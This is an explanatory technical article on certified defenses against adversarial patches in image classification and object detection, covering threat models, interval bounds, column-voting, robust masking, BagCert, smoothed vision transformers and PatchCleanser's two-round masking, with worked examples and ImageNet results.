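# Certified defenses against adversarial patches and camouflage in object detection

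## What does it mean to certify a defense against an adversarial patch?

An adversarial patch is a bounded region of an image whose pixels an attacker sets freely to change the output of an image-recognition model. The attacker usually prints a pattern and attaches it to an object such as a road sign, shirt or vehicle, so that every photograph of the scene already contains it. A certified defense is a recognition system with a mathematical proof that no pattern can change a given result, for a stated size, shape and number of patches. *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first one. *Short* (Xiang, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 17 such defenses, only two of which dealt with finding objects in a scene.

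This work matters to armed forces because drones and surveillance systems use object detectors to find vehicles and people, and an opponent can paint or cover whatever they want to hide. The striped Russian trucks in RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks* (June 2026) are one such attempt.

### What classifiers and detectors output

An image classifier assigns a whole image one label from a fixed list, for example "panda" or "stop sign". It computes a score for every label and returns the label with the highest score. Much of the research on certified defenses uses ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Researchers commonly crop these photographs to 224 × 224 pixels.

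An object detector returns a list of bounding boxes. Each box has a class label, a confidence between 0 and 1, and four coordinates that define a rectangle in the image. The operator sets a confidence threshold, and the detector drops every box below it. An attacker can therefore hide a truck by pushing the confidence of its box below the threshold, without making the detector mistake the truck for something else.

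Researchers score a detector by comparing its boxes with hand-drawn ones. The usual measure of fit is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Two 100 × 100 pixel boxes, one shifted sideways by 50 pixels, share 5,000 pixels and cover 15,000 in total, so their IoU is one third. A predicted box counts as correct if its label is right and its IoU with the hand-drawn box exceeds a set value, often 0.5. Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. If a test set contains ten trucks and the detector returns eight boxes, six of them correct, precision is 75% and recall is 60%. Hiding attacks make a detector miss objects, which lowers recall, and phantom-object attacks make it report objects that aren't there, which lowers precision.

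### What the attacker may and may not do

Any proof needs an exact statement of the attacker's powers, the threat model. In the notation of Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues (2022), in *ObjectSeeker*, an attacked image x′ has the form

x′ = x ⊙ r + x″ ⊙ (1 − r), with r ∈ R.

Here x is the original image and r is a grid of the same width and height, with zeros inside the patch and ones everywhere else. The sign ⊙ stands for multiplication pixel by pixel. The first term thus keeps the original image outside the patch, and the second fills the patch with pixels from x″, an image that the attacker composes at will. The set R contains every region that the attacker may use, and so fixes the number, size, shape and possible positions of the patches. (Some papers swap the zeros and ones in r, with no change of meaning.)

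Within these limits, the attacker may place the patch anywhere R allows, in many papers even on top of the object, and may use any colors. The attacker also has full knowledge of the model, its weights and the defense (a white-box setting), and can design the patch against that particular system. The attacker may not change pixels outside the region, or add a second patch when R provides for only one. *ObjectSeeker* also excludes patches that cover the whole object, since no detector or human could then find it. For detectors, it classifies patch positions as far-patch (distant from the object), close-patch (near it) or over-patch (overlapping it).

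This threat model differs from an older one, in which the attacker may change every pixel in the image, but only slightly. Such changes are hard to make to a physical object, whereas anyone can attach a sticker. Small patches are also effective. In *PatchGuard*, Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020) attacked ResNet-50, a standard classifier, with patches covering 3% of the pixels, causing it to mislabel 99.9% of 5,000 random ImageNet images.

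Testing every possible patch is infeasible. A 32 × 32 square covers about 2% of a 224 × 224 image and can be placed in 193 × 193 = 37,249 positions. At each position the attacker controls 1,024 pixels with three color values each, and each of those 3,072 values can usually take 256 levels.

### Why testing was not enough

The first defenses were designed to clean the image before recognition. Digital watermarking (DW), which Jamie Hayes proposed in 2018, blanks out areas where the model's output is unusually sensitive to the pixels. Local gradient smoothing (LGS), a 2019 method by Naseer, Khan and Porikli, tones down areas where neighboring pixels differ sharply, as they tend to do inside a patch. Both are empirical defenses, which means the evidence for them comes from tests against specific attacks.

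Chiang and colleagues repeated those tests on ImageNet classifiers. They largely reproduced the published results with an attack that ignored the cleaning step, but most of the protection disappeared once the attacker took that step into account.

| Defense | Attacker's knowledge | 42 × 42 patch | 52 × 52 patch | 60 × 60 patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LGS | ignores the defense | 78% | 75% | 71% |
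| LGS | accounts for the defense | 14% | 5% | 3% |
| DW | ignores the defense | 56% | 49% | 45% |
| DW | accounts for the defense | 13% | 8% | 5% |

The percentages are accuracy under attack. Even the successful attack was restricted, because Chiang and colleagues followed the original tests and allowed patches only in the corners of the image.

Worst-case accuracy is the share of images that the model still labels correctly when the attacker finds the best possible patch and position for each one. Testing a model against an actual attack gives only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, because the attack may fall short of the best one. A proof gives a lower bound. For one of their own models on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, Chiang and colleagues measured 93.9% accuracy under attack with a 2 × 2 patch and proved that worst-case accuracy was at least 91.6%. A stronger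 attack with a patch of that size could therefore lower the measured accuracy by at most 2.3 percentage points.

Later empirical defenses are better, but they are open to the same doubt. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared nine empirical and two certified defenses on person detectors. Attacks built with knowledge of the defense easily bypassed SAC, which segments the patch and removes it, but PAD, which uses a large segmentation model, resisted them well. Zheng and colleagues attribute PAD's resistance to the difficulty of optimizing an attack through such a complex model. This is only a weak reason for confidence in PAD, because the inventors of LGS had also claimed that it resisted a leading method for attacking defended models.

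In the same benchmark, the certified defenses performed worse than PAD, an uncertified defense, against one known attack, T-SEA. With one patch in the scene and the YOLOv3 detector, average precision (a score from 0 to 100 that combines precision and recall over all confidence thresholds) was 32.2 without any defense, 86.6 with PAD, and 68.5 and 69.2 with the certified systems DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker. PAD's result does not guarantee a minimum level of performance against other attacks, so a buyer who expects a capable opponent may reasonably accept a lower score in exchange for a certified lower bound.

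### The first certificate

Chiang and colleagues obtained their proof by interval bound propagation, a method that other researchers had devised for faint changes to the whole image. For a given patch position, every pixel inside the patch may take any value from 0 to 1, and every pixel outside keeps its known value, so a lower and an upper limit for each pixel cover all possible attacks there. The verifier carries these limits through the network layer by layer. If a layer multiplies its input by weights W and adds b, an interval with center c and half-width h becomes one with center Wc + b and half-width |W|h, where |W| holds the absolute values of the weights; simple steps such as setting negative values to zero apply directly to both limits. If the lowest possible score of the true label is at least as high as the highest possible score of every other label, no patch at that position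 can change the result. The verifier repeats this for every position and certifies the image only if all of them pass. On MNIST the method certified 91.6% of images against a 2 × 2 patch and 62.0% against a 5 × 5 patch. On CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 color photographs in ten classes, it certified 24.9% against a 5 × 5 patch, and accuracy without any attack fell from 66.5% to 33.9%. A larger network reached 30.3% certified accuracy and 47.8% accuracy without attack, but only because the team trained it on a sample of patch positions; training on all of them would have taken almost 15 days. The number of positions grows with the square of the image's width, and the intervals are generally much wider than the range of values the network can really reach. Chiang and colleagues judged the method unlikely to scale to ImageNet.

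### Correct answer or warning

A certificate is a proof that no attack within the threat model can change a given result. *CrossCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2024) formally states the two main versions of this guarantee in the literature. Here, g(x) is the label that the system returns for image x.

- Certified recovery: g(x′) = g(x) for every attacked version x′ that R allows. The system returns the same label as it would have done without the patch.
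- Certified detection of attacks: whenever g(x′) differs from g(x), the system raises a warning. It may be wrong under attack, but never silently.

"Detection" in the second term means noticing an attack and is unrelated to object detectors. Both definitions compare the attacked image with the clean one, so a model that labels a clean image of a panda "cat" could still have a valid certificate for "cat". *PatchCensor* (2021) explicitly cautions that certified robust does not mean certified correct. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and for which a certificate exists. It can never exceed clean accuracy, the accuracy on unattacked images.

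For detectors, a certificate applies to a single object, so one image can contain a pedestrian with a certificate and a car without one. Certified recall is the share of labeled objects in a test set that the detector provably finds under any attack in the threat model. "Finds" may mean only that a box with the right label covers some minimum part of the object.

Recovery is the harder goal. In *PatchGuard++*, Xiang and Mittal (2021) relaxed it to require either a correct answer or an alert, arguing that a self-driving car can respond to an alert by handing control back to its driver. Against a square patch covering 2% of the pixels on ImageNet, the earlier PatchGuard certified recovery for 26.0% of images, with a clean accuracy of 54.6%. PatchGuard++, built on the same kind of network, certified a correct answer or an alert for 45.4%, with a clean accuracy of 56.1%.

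As Xiang and colleagues point out in their survey, the weaker promise does not prevent an attacker from making the system raise the alarm constantly and never return an answer. Where no driver or operator can take over, a constant alarm may serve the attacker as well as a wrong label would. Zhou and colleagues designed CrossCert partly to address this problem. For up to 44.68% of ImageNet images, it guarantees that a patch will neither change the label nor trigger a warning.

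### A certificate is always relative to R

Suppose a defender blanks out a 32 × 32 square of the image, runs the model, and repeats this with the square at every possible position. If the attacker's patch is also 32 × 32, the square covers it completely in one of these runs, and a proof can build on that run. A 40 × 40 patch has 1,600 pixels, and the square covers at most 1,024 of them, so at least 576 attacker-controlled pixels remain in every run. The attack may still fail, but the certificate no longer holds because the proof requires a run with no attacker-controlled pixels.

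A guarantee does carry over to smaller patches. An attacker who controls a 40 × 40 square can alter only part of it, so a proof for that square also covers every 32 × 32 patch and, as Chiang and colleagues note, any other shape that fits inside. A long thin strip with the same number of pixels does not fit, so it needs a separate calculation. For MNIST models trained against squares, Chiang and colleagues found that certified accuracy for 25-pixel patches fell from 59.7% for a square to 32.4% for a line.

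Like some other defenses, ObjectSeeker can run without any information about the patch, but its certificates still need that information. In *ObjectSeeker*, Xiang and colleagues call certification without a stated patch impossible, because nobody can prove robustness against an attacker of unknown or unlimited power. A certified accuracy or recall is therefore meaningless unless its R is stated.

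R is also defined in image pixels, not centimeters on the object. The same printed square covers more pixels as the camera approaches, a problem the 2023 survey raises for cars. A flat patch that is 32 pixels wide from 100 meters away is 40 pixels wide from 80 meters, so the certificate for a 32-pixel square no longer applies.

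## How do voting defenses limit what a patch can change?

Voting defenses make many separate predictions, each from a small region of the image, and combine them into one label. A patch of a given size can change only the predictions whose regions it overlaps, and geometry gives the maximum number of these. If changing that many votes could not overturn the leading label, no patch of that size can. The proof does not depend on what the network computes inside each region, and it avoids the interval calculation of Chiang and colleagues, which is impractical for large photographs.

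Ordinary classifiers do not limit what a patch can change. ResNet-50 computes a grid of local features and averages them before it assigns a label. The part of the image that can influence one of these features, called its receptive field, is 483 × 483 pixels, larger than a whole ImageNet picture. When Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues attacked ResNet-50 with patches covering 3% of the pixels, the share of wrong local predictions rose from 59.9% to 84.4%. The patches also produced extremely high local scores for a wrong label, and a few such scores can dominate an average. A voting defense therefore needs small receptive fields and some limit on how much each region can contribute.

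### Classifying one column at a time

In *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, Levine and Feizi (2020) developed derandomized smoothing, the best-known voting defense, from an older method of their own. The older method defended against attackers who could change a limited number of scattered pixels. It classified an image many times, each time keeping a few randomly chosen pixels and blanking out the rest, and took the most common label. For MNIST digits, the best setting kept 45 of 784 pixels. There are about 4 × 10⁷³ ways to choose those pixels, so a defender can only try a sample, and the certificate holds with high probability rather than certainty.

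A patch is easier to avoid than scattered changes because its pixels lie together. In an 8 × 8 pixel image with a 3 × 3 patch, four pixels chosen at random include at least one from the patch 46% of the time, but a randomly placed 2 × 2 block that can wrap around the image edges overlaps the patch only 25% of the time. Levine and Feizi therefore kept a single connected region of the image, either a square block or a full-height column.

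In the column version, the defender keeps a column s pixels wide and replaces everything else with a special value that no real pixel can have. A network called the base classifier then votes on the label. The defender repeats this for every starting position, wrapping columns from the right edge to the left, so an image w pixels wide yields exactly w columns. The system returns the label with the most votes. Trying every column makes the vote count exact, so the certificate has no probability of error. On CIFAR-10, using every column instead of a random sample raised certified accuracy against a 5 × 5 patch by nearly seven percentage points.

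The base classifier votes for each label whose score exceeds a threshold, so it can abstain on a column or vote for several labels. On MNIST, where many columns are entirely black, this raised certified accuracy on the validation images from 22.2% to 53.2%. It made little difference on CIFAR-10, where nearly every column contains something.

### How large the lead must be

Suppose a patch m pixels wide occupies the horizontal positions i to i + m − 1. A column that starts at position x covers x to x + s − 1. The two overlap exactly when the column starts no later than the patch ends and ends no earlier than the patch starts:

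i − s + 1 ≤ x ≤ i + m − 1.

This range contains m + s − 1 starting positions, so the patch touches at most

Δ = m + s − 1

columns, wherever it lies. The votes of all other columns stay as they were.

In the worst case, all Δ touched columns had voted for the correct label and the attacker turns every one of them to the same wrong label. The correct label then loses Δ votes and its rival gains Δ, so the lead shrinks by 2Δ. If n_c is the number of votes for label c on the clean image, the result is certain to survive when

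n_c > n_c′ + 2Δ for every other label c′.

(Levine and Feizi also accept a lead of exactly 2Δ if their rule for breaking ties favors c.)

For an image 224 pixels wide, columns of width 19 and a 32 × 32 patch, Δ is 32 + 19 − 1 = 50, so the lead must exceed 2Δ = 100 votes for a certificate. Suppose 120 columns vote "truck", 15 vote "tractor", and no other label gets more than 15 votes. The lead is 105, and even the worst attack leaves "truck" ahead by 70 to 65. With 110 votes for "truck", the lead would be 95, the worst attack would leave "truck" behind by 60 to 65, and the image would get no certificate. Such an attack may still be impossible in practice, since this worst case requires the patch to switch 50 columns from "truck" to "tractor" at once. If every column casts one vote and only two labels receive any, the winner needs at least 163 of the 224 votes for a certificate.

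For blocks, the same argument applies both horizontally and vertically, so a patch touches at most (m + s − 1)² blocks. In the example above, that is 2,500 of 50,176 blocks, or 5%, while the patch touches 22% of the columns. However, a 19 × 19 block contains less than 1% of the image, compared with 8.5% for a column, so it gives the base classifier far less information. Levine and Feizi obtained better certified accuracy with columns on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, though the difference was small on CIFAR-10. Columns also require only 224 runs of the base classifier, compared with 50,176 for blocks.

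The patch size m appears only in the certificate. The system computes its votes the same way for any patch size, so the defender can work out afterwards which results hold against a 20-pixel patch and which hold against a 40-pixel one. On CIFAR-10, the best column width hardly depended on the patch size, so one trained model can be used for many patch sizes.

Column smoothing has a serious weakness against low, wide patches, because only the patch's width matters for Δ. Metzen and Yatsura (2021), in *Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers*, tested it on CIFAR-10 against patches of different shapes with an area of 24 pixels. Its certified accuracy fell close to 0% for patches 24 pixels wide and 1 high, or 12 wide and 2 high. With columns of width 4, the best setting for CIFAR-10, a 24-pixel-wide patch touches 27 of the 32 columns, so certification would require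 a lead of more than 54 votes when there are only 32. Using rows instead would create the same weakness against tall, narrow patches. Metzen and Yatsura conclude that column smoothing is not a general patch defense, which is correct if the attacker can choose the shape. The high scores of column-based systems therefore apply only to squares and other shapes no wider than the stated square.

Against 5 × 5 square patches on CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi's method certified 57.6% of images, with a clean accuracy of 83.8%. The interval method certified 30.3%, with a clean accuracy of 47.8%. On MNIST, the interval method certified more images than theirs, 60.4% compared with 52.4%. Their method was also usable on ImageNet, where it certified 13.9% of 299 × 299 pixel images against a 42 × 42 patch, with a clean accuracy of 44.6%.

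### Using the position of the corrupted votes

The 2Δ rule allows for an attacker who can pick any Δ votes in the whole image. A real patch corrupts neighboring votes. Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues illustrate the difference with a row of eleven votes,

C, C, W, C, C, W, C, C, W, C, C,

where C is a vote for the correct label, W is a vote for a wrong one, and the attacker can corrupt three. The correct label leads 8 to 3. Plain counting requires a lead of more than 6, because three C votes turned into W votes would give the wrong label a 6 to 5 win. But the patch corrupts three consecutive votes, and any three consecutive votes in this row include one that is already W. The attacker can therefore turn only two, and the correct label wins 6 to 5.

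Their system, PatchGuard, uses this. It works with any network that has small receptive fields, including the column classifier of Levine and Feizi, which they call DS-ResNet. They also use BagNet, a variant of ResNet-50 in which 1 × 1 filters replace many of the 3 × 3 filters. A 3 × 3 filter combines each position with its eight neighbors, so each added layer of these filters widens the receptive field, while a 1 × 1 filter leaves it unchanged. BagNet-17 has a receptive field of 17 × 17 pixels. In a single run, it produces a 26 × 26 grid of local scores for each label, from regions that start 8 pixels apart.

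In each direction, a patch p pixels wide reaches at most (p + r − 1)/d grid positions, rounded up, where r is the width of the receptive field and d the distance between neighboring regions. With d = 1 this is the column formula again. A 32 × 32 patch gives (32 + 17 − 1)/8 = 6, so all corrupted scores lie in one 6 × 6 window, 36 of the 676 positions. Nothing limits how high these 36 scores can go, and PatchGuard deals with that by a procedure called robust masking:

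1. For each label, take its grid of local scores and set negative scores to zero.
2. Slide the 6 × 6 window over the grid and find the position with the highest total.
3. Delete the scores in that window.
4. Add up the remaining scores and return the label with the highest sum.

For a wrong label, let t be the sum of its scores outside the patch's window, which the attacker cannot alter, and let e be the sum that the attacker creates inside it. Step 2 finds the window with the highest total, e′, and the procedure deletes that window's scores, so the final sum is t + e − e′. The patch's own window is among the candidates, so e′ is at least as large as e. The final sum therefore cannot exceed t, however high the attacker makes the scores inside the patch.

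The attacker can lower the correct label's sum most by reducing every score inside the patch's window to zero. Step 3 then deletes another window, which contains genuine evidence, leaving the lowest sum the correct label can have. The image has a certificate if this sum is at least t for every wrong label and every possible position of the patch's window. In the row of eleven votes, the wrong label keeps at most 2. The correct label loses two votes to the patch and at most two more to the deletion, so it keeps at least 4 and the certificate holds.

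Deleting a window from every image, attacked or not, lowered clean accuracy only from 95.5% to 95.0% on ImageNette, a subset of ImageNet with ten easily distinguished classes. It certified 86.7% of images against a patch covering 2% of the pixels. Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues also tried deleting a window only when it held more than a share T of a label's total score. This loosens the bound on a wrong label from t to t/(1 − T), and certified accuracy fell quickly as T rose.

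PatchGuard achieved 26.0% certified accuracy on ImageNet with BagNet-17, nearly twice the 14.0% it reports for derandomized smoothing. The gain depends on training as well as masking. During training, the team deleted the window with the strongest evidence for the correct label, which forces the network to rely on evidence from several places. Without that step, certified accuracy was only 13.3%. Masking raised the certified accuracy of the column classifier, which the team could not train this way, from 14.0% to just 15.7%.

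PatchGuard also requires the defender to fix the window before the system runs, and its certificates do not cover patches that need a larger one. On ImageNette, choosing too large a window reduced certified accuracy only slightly: a window for patches of 4.5% of the pixels still certified 86.0% of images against a 1% patch, compared with 89.0% for a window of the right size. The method fails when the window fills the grid, which happens with a patch of 192 × 192 pixels, since (192 + 17 − 1)/8 = 26. The defender calculates the window separately for height and width, so the shape of the patch matters less than in column smoothing. For rectangles of about 2,300 pixels, from 16 × 144 to 144 × 16, certified accuracy on ImageNet stayed between 11.7% and 15.3%. However, the defender has to know the shape in advance.

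### Limiting each vote, and training for the certificate

*Clipped BagNet*, by Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2020), keeps corrupted scores in the sum but limits their size. It passes each local score u through tanh(0.05u − 1), which lies between −1 and 1. At each position a patch reaches, it can at worst set the correct label's score to −1 and a rival's to 1, so a patch that reaches k positions can shift the difference between their totals by at most 2k in the rival's favor. The defense certifies the image if the predicted label leads by more than 2k in the positions that the patch cannot reach. This is simpler than robust masking, but it certified only 7.1% of ImageNet images against a 2% patch. Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues attribute the gap between the two defenses to the corrupted values that remain in Clipped BagNet's sum and to its lack of special training.

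BagCert (Metzen and Yatsura) returns to votes of 0 or 1. A network similar to BagNet produces all the votes in one run, and a location may vote for several labels or for none. For each possible patch position, the verifier sets aside the locations the patch can reach and counts the correct label's lead among the rest. If the patch can reach k locations, the lead must exceed k, because in the worst case all k vote for the rival and none for the correct label. In the row of eleven votes, the correct label leads 6 to 2 outside any three neighbors, and this lead of 4 is enough because it exceeds 3. Running totals let the verifier check all positions of a rectangular patch quickly.

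Using the same ImageNet network, Metzen and Yatsura measured certified accuracy against a 2% patch at 22.9% with the position-based condition and 18.9% with plain counting. Clean accuracy was the same in both cases because the network and its labels were identical. On CIFAR-10, the position-based condition raised certified accuracy by about three points.

BagCert also trains its network directly to widen the correct class's lead in votes. Training adjusts a network by following the slope of its output, but a hard vote steps from 0 to 1 and is flat almost everywhere, so BagCert uses the slope of a smooth S-shaped curve during training instead. The training objective rewards a larger lead up to a chosen limit and does not assume a particular patch size. On CIFAR-10, a single model reached 86% clean accuracy and certified 60% of images against 5 × 5 patches and at least 40% against rectangles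 covering 24 pixels, whatever their proportions. BagCert is therefore a much better choice than column smoothing when the attacker can choose the patch's shape.

### A better base classifier

*Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (Salman, Jain et al., 2022) keeps the column voting and its certificate but replaces the base classifier with a vision transformer (ViT). A ViT cuts the image into small square tiles and relates all of them to each other in every layer. It can leave out tiles that are completely blank. A convolutional network such as ResNet-50 has to process the blank area too, and it combines distant parts of the column only gradually over many layers.

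With 19-pixel columns and a 2% patch on ImageNet, certified accuracy was 18.3% with ResNet-50 as the base classifier, 31.6% with ViT-S (a transformer of similar size) and 38.3% with the larger ViT-B. Salman and colleagues also found that they could use wider columns at test time than in training. Widening them from 19 to 37 pixels raises the number of columns that a 32 × 32 patch can touch from 50 to 68, and the required lead from above 100 votes to above 136. Certified accuracy still barely changed, at 38.2%, presumably because the base classifier labeled more columns correctly, while clean accuracy rose from 69.3% to 73.2%.

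The table shows ImageNet results from 2020 to 2022 that Salman and colleagues compiled. Certified accuracy is for one square patch covering the stated share of the pixels.

| System | Clean accuracy | Certified, 1% patch | Certified, 2% patch | Certified, 3% patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, no defense | 76.1% | – | – | – |
| ViT-B, no defense | 81.8% | – | – | – |
| Clipped BagNet (2020) | 49.5% | 13.4% | 7.1% | 3.1% |
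| Derandomized smoothing (2020) | 44.4% | 17.7% | 14.0% | 11.2% |
| PatchGuard with BagNet-17 (2020) | 54.1–55.1% | 32.3% | 26.0% | 19.7% |
| BagCert (2021) | 45.3% | – | 22.9% | – |
| Smoothed ViT-S, width 19 (2022) | 63.5% | 36.8% | 31.6% | 27.9% |
| Smoothed ViT-B, width 19 (2022) | 69.3% | 43.8% | 38.3% | 34.3% |
| Smoothed ViT-B, width 37 (2022) | 73.2% | 43.0% | 38.2% | 34.1% |

PatchGuard's figures come from three models, one for each patch size, while each smoothed transformer is a single model. Derandomized smoothing can also do better than its row in the table shows. Salman and colleagues got 18.3% instead of 14.0% from a ResNet-50, mainly by stopping its training at a better moment. When the patch covers 2% of the pixels, even the best system in the table certifies little more than half of the images it labels correctly.

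By 2023 voting had a strong competitor in pixel masking. *Architecture-agnostic Iterative Black-box Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) divides the leading methods into derandomized smoothing and pixel masking, which PatchCleanser uses to cover parts of the image and compare the results. *Filtered-ViT* (2025) still uses Levine and Feizi's formulas as a reference, but objects that their guarantees depend on assumptions about patch size and placement that do not always hold in practice, for instance in medical images with irregular flaws in several places. The objection is fair for patch size and number, but a single patch can lie anywhere in the image without affecting the certificate.

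### Why small receptive fields lower clean accuracy

Without a defense, BagNet-17 classifies 56.5% of ImageNet images correctly, almost 20 percentage points fewer than ResNet-50. Robust masking for a 2% patch lowers accuracy by only about two more points. Most of PatchGuard's loss in clean accuracy therefore comes from the small receptive field rather than the masking.

A 17 × 17 square is about 0.6% of a 224 × 224 picture. In a photograph of a truck, it may contain a piece of tire or tarpaulin, which could belong to many other things. Adding up the local scores does not restore the missing information, because the sum is the same however the pieces are arranged. The pieces are often enough to tell apart ten very different classes, as in ImageNette, where BagNet-17 reaches 95.9% accuracy, against 99.6% for ResNet-50. The loss is much larger with 1,000 classes, many of which share colors and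 textures.

Small receptive fields also mean that few regions predict the correct label. The rest predict a wrong label or none, so the correct regions need very high scores to outweigh them. Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues tested this on ImageNette by clipping all local scores to between 0 and 5. Accuracy fell from 99.6% to 99.0% for ResNet-50, from 95.9% to 87.9% for BagNet-17, and from 92.5% to 73.8% for BagNet-9, whose receptive field is 9 × 9 pixels. This suggests why Clipped BagNet performs so poorly, since clipping limits the scores of the few correct regions as well as those the attacker controls.

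A wider receptive field restores accuracy but lets the patch affect more of the grid. On CIFAR-10 images enlarged to 192 × 192 pixels, a patch covering 6.2% of the image corrupts a 7 × 7 window for BagNet-9, 8 × 8 for BagNet-17 and 10 × 10 for BagNet-33. Across these three models, clean accuracy rose from 75.0% to 83.3% to 87.9%, while certified accuracy fell from 37.5% to 26.8% to 20.6%. The smoothed transformers reduce this trade-off because they draw more information from each column, but they do not remove it. ViT-B loses 8.6 points of clean accuracy on ImageNet when it votes on columns 37 pixels wide instead of classifying the whole image.

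## How does covering parts of the image produce a guarantee?

Voting defenses lose accuracy because each vote uses only a small piece of the image. Masking defenses instead blank out a region large enough to contain the patch and give the rest to an ordinary classifier. The defender does not know where the patch is, so the system tries masks all over the image and then decides which predictions to trust. Minority Reports, a 2020 defense by McCoyd, Wagner and others, used disagreement between these predictions only to raise an alarm. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) added a second round of masking that recovers the correct label. *PatchDEMUX* (2025), which adapts the method to classifiers that assign several labels to one image, still ranks PatchCleanser as the best certified defense for single-label classifiers.

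### Masks that contain every possible patch

A mask in PatchCleanser is a rectangle, usually a square, whose pixels the system sets to zero. For every patch that the threat model allows, at least one mask in the set must contain the whole patch. Xiang and colleagues call such a set R-covering, where R is the set of allowed patch regions. Placing a mask at every possible position would meet this condition, but a 24 × 24 mask has about 40,000 positions in a 224 × 224 image. Masks larger than the patch can be spaced further apart, so fewer are needed.

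For an image w pixels wide, a patch p pixels wide and q masks along each axis, the distance between neighboring masks (the stride) and the size of the masks are

stride = (w − p + 1) / q, rounded up,

mask side = p + stride − 1.

With w = 224, p = 32 and q = 6, the stride is 193/6, rounded up to 33, and the mask side is 32 + 33 − 1 = 64. The masks start at pixels 0, 33, 66, 99, 132 and 160, and the last one ends at the edge of the image. A 64-pixel mask that starts at pixel i contains a 32-pixel patch if the patch starts anywhere from i to i + 32. The six masks therefore cover patches starting at 0–32, 33–65, 66–98, 99–131, 132–164 and 160–192, which is every possible position. Using the same six positions on the vertical axis gives 6 × 6 = 36 masks. A 33-pixel patch would not always be fully covered, because one that starts at pixel 32 extends one pixel past the right edge of the first mask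 and one pixel past the left edge of the second.

The certificate depends on the classifier's predictions under every pair of masks. With 36 masks, this takes 666 predictions, of which 36 × 35 / 2 = 630 are for pairs of different masks and 36 are for masks paired with themselves, which are the single masks. Using fewer masks requires less computation, but the masks must be larger. With two masks per axis, the stride is 97 pixels and the mask side is 128 pixels, and two diagonally opposite masks together cover 63% of the image. On 5,000 ImageNet images, using this smaller set lowered certified accuracy against a 32 × 32 patch from 62.2% to 44.3%.

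Masks can also defend against an attacker who chooses the shape of the patch. Any rectangle of up to 502 pixels, 1% of the image, fits inside at least one of six shapes that range from 5 × 224 to 224 × 5. For example, a rectangle between 13 and 23 pixels high can be at most 38 pixels wide, so it fits inside a 23 × 38 shape. Xiang and colleagues generated masks for all six shapes and tested them together on 500 ImageNet images. Certified accuracy was 49.8%, compared with 68.2% when the attacker could use only squares. This loss is considerable, but column smoothing fails almost completely against wide, flat patches.

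### Two rounds of masking

PatchCleanser processes an image as follows:

1. Apply each of the 36 masks on its own and classify the 36 masked images. If all predictions agree, return that label.
2. If they disagree, find the most common label. Every mask that led to a different label is a dissenter.
3. Take a dissenter, keep its mask in place, and add each of the 36 masks in turn as a second mask. If all 36 of these predictions agree, return the dissenter's label. Otherwise discard the dissenter and try the next one.
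4. If no dissenter passes, return the most common label from step 1.

Suppose a photograph shows a truck with an adversarial patch, and only one mask covers the whole patch. With that mask, the predicted label is "truck". Of the other 35 masks, 33 give "tractor" and two give "bus", so "tractor" is the most common label and three masks give a different one. When the system tests a "bus" mask, the patch is still visible until one of the 36 second masks covers it. That changes the prediction to "truck", so the 36 predictions don't all agree and the system discards "bus". When the system tests the "truck" mask, the patch is already covered. The second masks hide only other, clean parts of the picture, all 36 predictions are "truck", and the system returns that label.

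On a clean image, the first 36 predictions usually agree. If a mask hides the object and leads to a wrong label, that label replaces the most common one only if the prediction stays the same under all of the second masks. This strict test helps explain why the defense loses so little accuracy on clean images.

### Why the output must be correct

The proof requires that the set of masks be R-covering and that the classifier label the clean image correctly under all 666 single and paired maskings. Xiang and colleagues call the second condition two-mask correctness.

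Now let an attacker add any patch that R allows. At least one mask contains it; call this mask M. The attacked image and the clean image differ only inside the patch, so they become identical once M blanks that area out. Every prediction with M in place is therefore the same as on the clean image, with or without a second mask, and by assumption it is correct. A wrong label would have to leave the procedure at one of three points, and M prevents each of them:

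- In step 1, a wrong label would need all 36 predictions to be wrong. The prediction under M is correct.
- In step 3, a dissenter with a wrong label would need the same wrong label under all 36 second masks. One of these second masks is M, and with M in place the prediction is correct.
- In step 4, the most common label can be wrong only if M is a dissenter. But all 36 predictions that combine M with a second mask are correct, so M passes the test in step 3 and the system has already returned the correct label.

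This argument holds whatever pixels the attacker chooses and whatever the network's structure. PatchCleanser needs only a function that takes an image and returns a label, without small receptive fields or narrow columns, so the defender can use the most accurate classifier available and replace it when a better one appears. *CertVLA* (2026) extends the argument to vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. It accepts the action computed under one mask only if the predictions stay consistent with that action whichever second mask is added.

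Checking two-mask correctness requires the clean image and its true label. Certified accuracy is therefore measured on a labeled test set, and certifying an image of unknown origin requires a different argument.

### Results on ImageNet

Xiang and colleagues built PatchCleanser around three classifiers: ResNetV2-50, a convolutional network; ViT-B/16, a vision transformer; and ResMLP-S24, which uses neither convolution nor transformer attention. The attacker could place one square patch anywhere in the image.

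| Classifier | No defense | 1% patch, clean / certified | 2% patch, clean / certified | 3% patch, clean / certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNetV2-50 | 82.3% | 81.7% / 58.4% | 81.6% / 53.0% | 81.4% / 50.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | 84.8% | 84.1% / 66.4% | 83.9% / 62.1% | 83.8% / 59.0% |
| ResMLP-S24 | 80.2% | 79.6% / 58.4% | 79.4% / 53.8% | 79.3% / 50.7% |

The defense lowers each classifier's clean accuracy by at most one percentage point. With the ViT, it also certifies far more images than the best smoothed transformer, which certified about 38% against a 2% patch. Part of the difference comes from the underlying network, since Salman and colleagues' undefended ViT-B was three points less accurate, but most comes from how much of the image the classifier receives. A 64 × 64 mask hides only 8.2% of the image, which is about as much as a 19-pixel column shows.

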